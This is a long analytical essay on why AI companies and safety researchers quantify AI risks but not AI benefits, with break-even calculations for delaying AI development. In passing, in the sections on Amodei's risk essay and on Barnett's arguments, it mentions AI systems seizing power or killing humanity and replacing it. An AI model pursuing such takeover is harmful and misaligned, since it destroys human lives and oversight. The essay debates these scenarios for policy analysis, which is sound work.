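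Independent researchers have reached similar results by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test with human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. But about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so part of the difference in injuries comes from having fewer people to injure.

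The comparison also assumes that each driverless mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of a train adds a car journey, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause more crashes overall, but that figure is too low. With an injury crash rate 82% lower, its cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

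RAND's model counts deaths, and there is too little evidence about deaths so far. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in only about six over Waymo's whole mileage. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in half as many, the difference could easily be due to luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths.

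The evidence for other companies is much worse, because Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage to compare. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that Tesla made in July. Even leaving aside what counts as "notable", average human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's newer service. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

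Good data from a few cities can also lead people to claim too much. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* criticises supporters who extrapolate from Waymo's results to tens of thousands of lives saved every year. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get no significant snow. The number of lives saved also depends on how many people use driverless cars, just as forecasts of AI's effect on productivity depend on how much of the economy it reaches.

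RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a driverless-vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the research. The model's inputs are explicit, so readers don't have to rely on that assurance. They can use newer evidence to replace RAND's assumption about how quickly the cars improve, and see how the results change.

### What a careful estimate for advanced AI would need

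The benefits of driverless cars are unusually easy to estimate, because people already drive and governments have counted road deaths for decades. An AI that speeds up all of science has no such baseline, but much of RAND's approach would still work.

An estimate should start from a specific policy choice. RAND asked how much harm waiting would do, which is easier to answer than how much driverless cars are worth altogether. For advanced AI, the choice might be whether to delay every new model by a year for safety tests. In the treatment example, if this delayed the treatment from 2032 to 2033, patients would lose its first year, an expected loss of 25% × 30,000 = 7,500 lives. That is 40% of the total benefit, because the first year is the only one without a rival drug.

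Naming the policy also makes the benefits and the risk comparable. The 7,500 lives are about one in a million of the world's eight billion people. If that treatment were AI's only benefit, the delay would save lives on balance as long as it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. At the other extreme, if AI would immediately end all deaths, a year's delay would lead to 170,000 × 365 = 62 million deaths, and it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to offset them. These figures count only deaths among people alive now and leave out other gains, such as wealth.

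The two break-even values differ by a factor of about 8,000, and a careful benefit estimate could narrow that range. Someone who thinks a year of tests would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% wouldn't need the estimate, because they can support the delay on this count whatever AI's medical benefits are. But someone who thinks the tests would cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points can't decide without knowing how many lives AI would save.

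The estimate should also measure benefits to medicine, road safety and productivity separately, each in its own unit, with a rule for counting benefits that fall into more than one area. A single total would hide a weak assumption about any one area.

Experts could then give ranges for each pathway. Medical researchers might estimate the earliest, most likely and latest dates for a treatment under each policy, its chance of working, and what other research would achieve by then. Anyone combining these estimates would have to account for shared causes. If AI is weaker than expected, it will probably help less with many diseases at once, so treating the estimates as unrelated would make the total look far too certain.

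Researchers should also be able to check some of the forecasts within a few years, such as how many drugs found with AI will pass their final trials by 2030. This would require better records than companies now publish. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require driverless-car companies to report their mileage by month and place. Drug companies would similarly have to report their failures, because ten successful drugs would be an impressive result from 20 candidates but a poor one from 1,000.

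## Why do AI companies and other optimists mostly write essays about the benefits?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had mostly talked about AI's risks and would probably continue to, and none of them was the difficulty of estimating its benefits.

One was leverage, meaning that people should work where their effort makes the most difference. He thinks market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits whatever anyone writes, unless a disaster prevents it, but that people's actions can greatly change the risks. For example, drug companies will use AI to look for cancer treatments because they can sell them, so an essay praising those treatments won't speed up their arrival much. But research on controlling AI might prevent a disaster that market forces wouldn't.

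Amodei's other reasons concern how such writing sounds. An AI company that keeps describing AI's benefits can seem to be spreading propaganda or distracting people from the dangers. He also dislikes it when leaders talk about AI like prophets bringing salvation. And he thinks the few people who discuss radical futures do so in a science-fiction tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space travel, which makes everyone else take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

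The leverage argument fits poorly with some of Amodei's later writing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that governments must change how they approve drugs if patients are to benefit quickly. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he expects AI to produce more candidates than they can handle. He wants regulators to start work now on standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. If he is right, the benefits also depend on what people do, and estimates of how many lives each reform might save would be useful.

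Leverage is a good reason for a safety researcher to work on safety, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to delay AI.

### Testing Amodei's prediction

Amodei predicts the speed of research by asking what would still hold it back if intelligence were plentiful. A million AI scientists wouldn't speed up research much if they spent most of their time waiting for mice to grow. The constraints he lists are slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the limits of physics.

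He thinks intelligence would still help biology a great deal. A small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

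From this he guesses that AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as often. Working ten times as fast for five to ten years gives his 50 to 100 years of progress. We can learn little about his uncertainty from this range, because both ends assume the same tenfold speed. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but he doesn't say how likely it is that AI only doubles or triples the speed.

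Amodei also doesn't estimate how much AI would speed up the progress in biology that major discoveries don't drive. He says these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. If they drive exactly half, and AI makes them ten times as fast but speeds up nothing else, progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and five to ten years bring only about 28 to 55 years of progress. He thinks the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries, so it might speed up too.

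Drug trials could be the slowest part. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most drugs barely work, and researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which worked very well, in nine months. He therefore allows about a year for each drug AI discovers. If trials still took seven to eight years, as they do today, a drug discovered three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients in year ten or eleven, at the end of his period or just after it. So his prediction depends on how many of AI's drugs work as well as those vaccines did, or on regulators becoming much faster.

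He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks AI could cut them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years. A 95% cut would take about 148 years, so his estimate requires cancer research to do better than its own trend.

He also predicts that the human lifespan will double to 150, partly because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. He acknowledges that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and that another doubling would require slowing ageing. He replies that long trends often continue by new means. That is weak evidence for another doubling, because the gains from preventing childhood deaths can't be repeated.

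The most important thing missing from Amodei's essay is the probability that AI would deliver the benefits it describes. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone lived to 150, they would have about 117, and the break-even risk of extinction would be 77/117, or 66%. If a successful AI had only a 10% chance of extending lifespans to 150, and otherwise had no effect on them, the expected gain would be 7.7 years and the break-even risk would fall to 16%, which is also compatible with Amodei's essay.

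Amodei's essay does better on the counterfactual. He measures progress in years of human research, which implies that the same advances would come decades later without AI. He doesn't estimate how many people would die waiting for them.

He is less confident outside medicine. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level of output per person in five to ten years. Growing from sub-Saharan Africa's level of about $2,000 to China's of about $13,000 would take a little over ten years at that rate, or about 12 if the population grows by 2.5% a year. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help peace and democracy by default.

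Amodei suggests that experts in biology, economics and international relations should get together to write a better version of the essay.

### Altman, Andreessen and Amodei's later essays

Other well-known optimists offer fewer details. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Shin (2023) describes it as a 7,000-word manifesto that foresees shared wealth and "super productivity". According to his firm's summary, in The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he also argued that open markets should shape AI rather than regulation, and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. He made much the same case three years later in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), where he says AI will expand what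 people can do rather than replace them. These arguments that AI will be good give a government little help in judging how large the benefits will be.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) two years after Andreessen's essay. He predicts that the gains to quality of life will be "enormous" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity*, 2025). His only figure is that scientists have told him AI has made them two or three times as productive, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. The workplace trials of 2023 to 2025 found gains of about 10% to 55%, though with weaker AI and mostly on simpler tasks than scientific research.

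Amodei has since written about risks in the same style as he wrote about benefits. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, covers dangers ranging from AI-assisted terrorism to AI systems that seize power. It puts no careful numbers on these risks, and Amodei warns that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He repeated that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but did not estimate how much safer the delay would make people or how many patients would die because of it. To save lives on balance, a two-year delay might have to cut the risk of extinction by anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6 percentage points, depending on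 how much AI would do for medicine.

Amodei also cites AI's benefits as a reason to reject a complete pause. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "there are great benefits to AI" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential instead of arguing for it, and calls this the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays.

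### Two cases against slowing down

Amodei's call for slower progress met opposition from people who expected to lose by it. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), an opinion article published in TIME the same month, opposes the slowdown. Its author, Ravi Kumar S, is the chief executive of Cognizant, which sells AI services to other companies. Constellation Research's *How Cognizant aims to bridge the AI value gap* reports Kumar saying that Cognizant's research projects $6 trillion in productivity from AI by 2030 and $14 trillion in new products and services. Kumar and a colleague also used the smaller figure in the title of an article, *The $6 trillion reinvention* (Kumar and Roberts, 2026). Like the consultancies' estimates, these figures come from a business that gains if its customers believe them.

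In a more philosophical post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a "moderate" existential risk. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. According to wolajacy, AI progress depends on ever-cheaper computing and a surge of investment. A pause would probably end the surge, and investors would be hard to win back, so only the slow improvement in computing would still drive progress.

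This argument by itself predicts a long delay rather than a permanent one, since computing would still get cheaper. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, had already rejected the idea that a pause would be more or less permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares opposing a pause for that reason to refusing to let anyone put out your burning clothes in case you never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people won't forget about it.

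Neither of them puts a number on this disagreement, but a simple calculation shows which numbers matter. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of extinction from superintelligence but might also mean that nobody ever builds it. The table gives the highest chance of a permanent halt at which the pause is still worthwhile. All the risks are invented, and the calculation ignores deaths during the delay.

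| Extinction risk now | Risk after a pause | Highest acceptable chance, if never building it is as bad as extinction | Highest acceptable chance, if life without it is half as good as life with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 2% |

In the top row, for example, building now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. A pause gives 95% if work restarts, so pausing is better if the chance of restarting is above 80/95, or about 84%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a permanent halt should therefore pause in the top row but not in the bottom one. The last column also shows why a benefit estimate matters, because the more superintelligence would improve life, the more we would lose from a permanent halt.

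### Why they write essays

Critics' first explanation is commercial interest. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of his statements seem more like "pitches" than thoughtful attempts to describe the future. Altman, Andreessen and Kumar all have money or a business at stake, but it is an inference that this shapes what they write, and their claims could be true even if it does.

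It also explains the optimism better than it explains the essays. A company that wants to promote AI can publish large estimates of its benefits instead, as Cognizant does. Anthropic published an estimate that AI like today's could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. And some people distrust companies' warnings as much as their promises. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that company leaders signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up, and concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risks.

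The fear of seeming to advertise is better documented, because Amodei states it himself. It can explain why Anthropic said little about benefits, and perhaps why it didn't quantify the largest ones, since outsiders might dismiss any figure from an AI company. But an essay about curing nearly all disease sounds at least as much like advertising as a quantitative model whose inputs anyone can change. Anthropic could also pay independent researchers to estimate the benefits and promise to publish whatever they found.

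These writers may also prefer visions because they are hard to prove wrong. None of them gives this reason, so it too is an inference, and it fits some of them better than others. No result could show that Altman's "enormous" was mistaken. Amodei takes more of a risk by giving dates. In 2024 he wrote that, if powerful AI came soon, his medical advances might arrive in seven to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he gave five to ten years, which is the same period. Someone trying to avoid being checked would probably have moved the dates. His forecast is still hard to prove wrong, because he says only that AI "could" do this, and the 2024 version also assumes that everything goes right.

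Perhaps the optimists think the benefits are too obvious to need measuring. Amodei comes close to saying so when he writes that there is "something blindingly obvious" about his vision of a good future. Even some of his strongest opponents agree that superintelligence could be wonderful. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object to rushing because they expect it would kill everyone before anybody enjoyed the benefits.

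This agreement may explain the lack of benefit estimates better than money does, though that is also an inference. When both sides accept that success would be wonderful, neither can win the argument by measuring the benefits, so they argue about the danger instead. But they can agree that the benefits would be huge and still have no idea how much would be lost in a two-year delay.

Habit may also be a reason. Weinberg notes in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem* that Amodei usually delivers his most important messages as essays on his own website, whatever the subject.

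### When an essay is better than a number

Amodei defends his approach by arguing that a concrete picture helps discussion more than a heavily hedged, abstract one. He has a point, because a precise number can be much less informative than it looks.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, an example from the optimists' side, accompanies the book *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies* and compares the risk from superintelligence with and without a pause. In the pause scenario, 12 secret laboratories each have a 38% chance of causing doom, and all of them must succeed for humanity to survive, so the calculator gives a risk of 99.7% (1 − 0.62¹²). In the open scenario, laboratories share what they learn, each has an 8% chance of failing, and only one needs to succeed, so the risk is close to zero.

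The result depends mostly on those two rules. If they were swapped, the risk would be below 0.001% for the 12 secret laboratories and 92% for 30 open ones. The precision of 99.7% is no evidence that secret laboratories would all have to succeed, or that one careless open laboratory could cause a disaster. An essay on those two questions would be more useful than the calculator's answer.

Essays can also address what should count as a benefit before anyone tries to add the benefits up. Amodei acknowledges that his vision reflects values and political choices that not everyone shares. People would disagree about whether a lifespan of 150 years is a benefit, and a total in dollars or years of life would hide that disagreement. A single total would also hide that Amodei is more confident about biology than about poverty, and least confident about politics.

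One advantage of the calculator is that a reader can find its weak point in a few minutes, because the rules and inputs are on the page. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is almost as easy to examine, because he explains where it comes from. Andreessen's and Altman's promises are much harder to examine. A better essay would keep Amodei's explanations and add rough ranges for a few quantities, such as the chance that AI speeds up biology by less than three times, the share of its drugs that would pass trials within two years, and the number of people who would die if those drugs came a year later. The group of experts Amodei proposed could supply all three.

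## Why have AI safety researchers put numbers on the risks and not the benefits?

Some safety researchers have a principled reason for not measuring AI's benefits. If everyone who might ever live counts, no gain to people alive today could outweigh even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction. Amodei has a compatible but much less sweeping reason for saying little about benefits, which is that markets will deliver most of them anyway.

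### Ten million years for one percentage point

The argument comes from Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". The cluster of galaxies around our own has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. At first, this seems to make faster technology the best cause to support.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. A standard utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing and counts people equally whenever they live, should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in a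 billion.

Someone who accepts this has no use for a better estimate of what AI would do for people alive now, because their decision would be the same whether AI cured every disease or none. Suppose AI gave each of the eight billion people alive now another 1,000 years, or 8 trillion years of life in total. A future population of 10²³ people would together live more years than that in a single second.

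The conclusion depends on humanity lasting a very long time if it survives AI. Harris's *Summary* describes a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if existential risks really are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. For example, if humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to last about five centuries, and 1% of that is five years rather than 10 million. At 0.1% per century, it could expect to last 100,000 years, and 1% would be 1,000 years. So the argument is stronger for people who think the world is fairly safe, or who expect the danger to pass. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to pass, partly because a safe superintelligence could protect people from other threats. But that protection is one of AI's benefits, so they need some estimate of it.

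Bostrom also limited the argument in 2003, writing that someone with a person-affecting view, who doesn't count it as a loss if people are never born, would have to balance safety against speed. His 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence is an attempt to strike that balance.

### A break-even calculation for people alive now

On a person-affecting view, a delay is worthwhile if

fall in risk × life-years lost in extinction > life-years forgone by waiting

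Whether to delay AI by a year for safety work can depend on how large its benefits would be. Extinction would lose 320 billion life-years if eight billion people had an average of 40 years left. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have given each of them two more years, a one-year delay loses 120 million life-years and has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.0375 percentage points to make up for them. If AI would have given each of them 40 more years, the delay loses 2.4 billion life-years and has to cut the risk by 0.75 points. Someone who expects a year of safety work to cut the risk by 0.3 points should therefore accept the delay if AI would add two years per person, but not if it would add 40.

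That version counts only the years people would have had without AI. Extinction would also cost everyone the extra years AI could have given them, and including these changes the result:

| Years AI would add to each life | Life-years forgone by a year's delay | Life-years lost in extinction | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 million | 336 billion | 0.04 points |
| 40 | 2.4 billion | 640 billion | 0.38 points |
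| 1,360 | 82 billion | 11.2 trillion | 0.73 points |

The last row uses Bostrom's assumption that people would live for 1,400 years. Such long lives increase both the loss from waiting and the loss from extinction, so the required fall in risk can never exceed 0.75 percentage points, the share of people who die in a year. Counting the longer lives only in the loss from waiting, while leaving the loss from extinction at 320 billion, would wrongly suggest that a year's delay has to cut the risk by 26 points. The table leaves out other gains, such as wealth, which could raise the required fall further.

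Two people on opposite sides of the debate have agreed on roughly this ceiling. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, proposed a threshold in the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), a post arguing that governments would regulate AI badly. He said a one-year pause should have to reduce the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, to match the world's yearly death rate before the pandemic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who supports some AI regulation and had recently left OpenAI, agreed with that threshold for people who mostly care about helping present humans.

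Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about whether a pause would reduce the risk by more than that. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much more than 10% and doubted that a pause would remove much of it. A better estimate of the benefits couldn't change Kokotajlo's mind, because ten points is 13 times the highest figure the table could produce. High estimates of the risk therefore give some safety researchers another reason not to measure the benefits, one that doesn't depend on any view about the far future.

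In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to examine whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly danger from AI and the delay to its development. Under one policy, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models a year later than it otherwise would. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and doesn't convert one into the other. Few readers would need the conversion to decide whether a 67-point fall in risk was worth the loss. But the 75% is a judgment borrowed from the AI Futures Project, and someone who starts from 2% would need to know what the lost services were worth.

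### What safety advocates do in their own calculations

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates the value of delaying human-level AI by a day, without counting AI's benefits. The forum belongs to a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. If AI has a 10% chance of killing 10 billion people, a day's delay gives them an expected billion extra days of life, even if it does nothing for safety. The charity evaluator GiveWell can buy a day of life for about $0.50, so the post values the delay at around $500 million.

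The author, who posted the piece as an unpolished draft, considers the objection that delay makes life worse in the meantime and calls the effect negligible. That is nearly true if AI would add little to people's lives. About 170,000 people die each day. If AI would have given each of them two more years, a one-day delay loses about 110 million days of life, after allowing for the 10% chance of disaster. That is a ninth of what the delay gains. If AI would have given them 40 more years, the delay loses 2.2 billion days, more than twice what it gains, and the $500 million benefit becomes a loss.

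A LessWrong post defending the movement to pause AI includes the benefits, but as round powers of ten. It compares building superintelligence by 2034, with a 50% chance of success, to waiting until 2100, with a 70% chance. The author values success at $10²⁶, about the yearly output of a trillion Earths, and subtracts 1% of that, $10²⁴, for all the preventable suffering and death during the 66-year wait. Waiting has the higher expected value, about $7 × 10²⁵ compared with $5 × 10²⁵, and the author doubts that any reasonable choice of numbers would change the conclusion.

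The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that waiting loses 1% of the value of success, but hardly at all on what that value is, because it multiplies both sides of the calculation. Waiting is better only if the loss is less than two sevenths of the value, or about 29%. Someone who counts all future generations might think even 1% is too high, but for someone who counts only people alive today, the loss would be well over 29%, since most of them would die before 2100. So reasonable estimates of the loss can lead to opposite conclusions, and people's choice of estimate depends on their ethical view.

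Counting present deaths can produce the opposite result. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, by a reader who agreed with most of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the deaths a ten-year pause in AI development would cause with the deaths it would prevent. (An "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, wants AI to develop faster.) At today's death rate, the pause means 600 million more deaths. If it halves a 10% risk of extinction, it saves an expected 5% of eight billion people, or 400 million, so by this calculation the pause causes more deaths than it prevents.

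But deaths are the wrong unit here. A commenter pointed out that postponing a certain extinction by ten years would also count as 600 million extra deaths, even though people would live about 80 billion more years in total. If we count life-years instead, including the extra years on both sides as in the table above, this pause is worthwhile unless AI would add more than 80 years to each life. The post doesn't estimate how many years AI would add.

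### Safety advocates who have counted the benefits

Some people who worry about AI have taken its benefits seriously. In 2023 a journalist replied to someone on Twitter who had objected to calls for a moratorium on AI because people with terminal illnesses can't wait. The journalist agreed that this is a real drawback. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. AI could increase the number of top biomedical researchers from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, so someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should think there's a good chance of one within years of such AI. The journalist has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living much longer, but still wants a slowdown because the risk seems too high.

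The post describes the harm from delay more fully than most arguments for speed do. But it doesn't estimate how many of the 150,000 daily deaths AI would prevent, or how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, so readers can't tell how close the decision is.

Damon Binder's "A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk", from July 2021, does have a formula. Gan lists it among the predecessors of the new pacing model. In Binder's model, a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from every other threat, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Waiting makes the superintelligence safer but leaves people exposed to those threats for longer. If the danger from launching it falls by a fraction λ each year, and the other threats carry a yearly extinction risk δ, the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to

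δ / (λ + δ)

If λ is 10% and δ is 0.1%, people should launch once the danger is down to 1%. If δ is 1%, they should launch at 9%. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

Binder estimates a benefit, but that benefit is also a reduction in existential risk. Binder assumes that the only goal is to reach a good future and ignores how much better some good futures might be than others. Cured diseases and higher incomes don't appear in the model. Leaving them out makes sense if one accepts the argument of "Astronomical Waste", but then even a safety researcher who models the upside can omit what a health or finance ministry would want to know.

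A participant in a later forum debate separated these two kinds of benefit. Taking everything into account, this person would accept about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year's delay. If human deaths were the only harm from waiting, the figure would drop to 0.002 points, far less than the 0.7 points that Barnett and Kokotajlo had discussed. Most of the 0.1 points therefore comes from the danger that wars, pandemics or other shocks would disrupt a careful slowdown.

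Others in the same community have worked on economic growth. The forum post *The AI Dilemma* explains and extends Jones's model, which weighs faster growth against extinction. It cites Tom Davidson's tentative 2021 estimate of a 30% probability that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100. That is a probability of an enormous economic gain, and it is about as hard to check as a p(doom), but readers can infer little from a growth rate about how many lives would be saved.

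### Does extinction by AI end the future?

Barnett (2026) has since argued, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, that the case from the far future fails for AI in particular. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth lifeless for good, but an AI that did so would still be there afterwards, and Barnett expects that it would build its own civilisation and spread through space. Eight billion people would die, which Barnett calls an absolute disaster, but the 10²³ future lives might still exist in another form. The loss would then be of the same order as AI's benefits to people alive today, so weighing one against the other would require estimates of both.

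A strict utilitarian counts wellbeing equally wherever it occurs, including in machines. According to another forum post, the usual case for delay therefore rests on a preference for the human species itself rather than on utilitarianism. On this view, people who cite Bostrom's enormous numbers are applying them to something a utilitarian might not consider a loss.

The usual reply is that machines may not be conscious, in which case a universe full of them would contain no wellbeing. Barnett thinks this wrongly assumes that biology has a special quality that computers can't reproduce. Others reply that AI systems probably wouldn't share human values, and would therefore fill the universe with something worse. The forum post argues that nobody knows what such systems would value, so their civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse.

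Barnett's argument needs more than uncertainty about how good an AI civilisation would be. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth as much as a human one or nothing. Extinction would then lose half the expected value of the future instead of all of it. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by two parts in a billion instead of one, which is still almost nothing. Bostrom's conclusion fails only if an AI civilisation would be about as good as a human one on average, with the chance that it is much better making up for the chance that it is worthless. Nobody has good evidence for or against that.

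Barnett's second objection is that people can't predict the effects of housing policy over 30 years, so they shouldn't claim to know what a delay would do over billions. This objection doesn't depend on the worth of machines. To appeal to the far future, supporters of delay have to show that it would put civilisation on a permanently better course, and not just postpone a transition to AI control that would happen anyway. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an effect of one part in a billion, because an unforeseen effect of that size could easily be in the opposite direction. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks a delay would cut the risk of extinction by several percentage points.

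Many people also care about humanity's survival without making any utilitarian calculation. One commenter admitted to valuing human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. That is an understandable reason to fear extinction, but it has no fixed weight, so anyone who holds it still has to decide how much of AI's benefits they would give up for humanity's survival.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten points, and would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The break-even calculation supports accepting the first delay however long people would live. It supports rejecting the second only if AI would add more than about six years to each life, and that estimate is missing. Barnett expects AI to add far more, and writes that a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might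 have saved. That number looks too high even if AI could prevent every death, since about 600 million people die in a decade at today's rate. Barnett calls for empirical work to estimate such quantities, but doesn't explain in the essay where the billion comes from or how many years each of those people would gain.

### Forecasters, recruits and funders

Most of the people who publish these arguments belong to a small community, and its habits, such as forecasting, may explain the gap as well as its philosophy does. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which contains the best-known chain of probabilities for an AI catastrophe, was a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and its reviewers included superforecasters. The community also funds forecasting tools. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders, a group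 of them recently decided to grant $275,000 to the prediction site Manifold Markets.

A taste for forecasting explains why researchers make estimates, but not why most of those estimates are about risk. The same culture produced Davidson's estimate of explosive growth. It also produced GiveWell's estimates of how many lives a donation saves, which are the kind of benefit figure missing for AI.

People also tend to enter the field because they were persuaded of the danger. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that arguments for working on AI's long-term effects have motivated many career changes and millions of dollars in donations. Garfinkel, who was a researcher at Oxford and supported the field's growth, thought the classic risk arguments had received too little scrutiny for that level of investment. If people joined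 before anyone had examined those arguments closely, they are unlikely to have waited for an estimate of the benefits. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also says forecasting research has found that experts consistently overestimate the dangers in their own field.

Barnett suspects a stronger influence than selection. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Barnett writes that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value in effective altruism and that disagreement provokes a strong backlash. Such a value would discourage people from publishing an estimate that made delay look harmful. The evidence for Barnett's claim is mixed. One commenter complained about the negative votes on Tabarrok's post, but another attributed them to the post's strong claims and few arguments. Barnett's own essay in favour of accelerating AI had a net score of +64 on the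 movement's main forum.

Funding is easier to document. By Manifund's estimate, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. It is allocating about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. It has a call for people to start new safety organisations, and it automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A researcher who wanted to estimate how many cancer deaths AI will prevent would struggle to present that as work on catastrophic risk.

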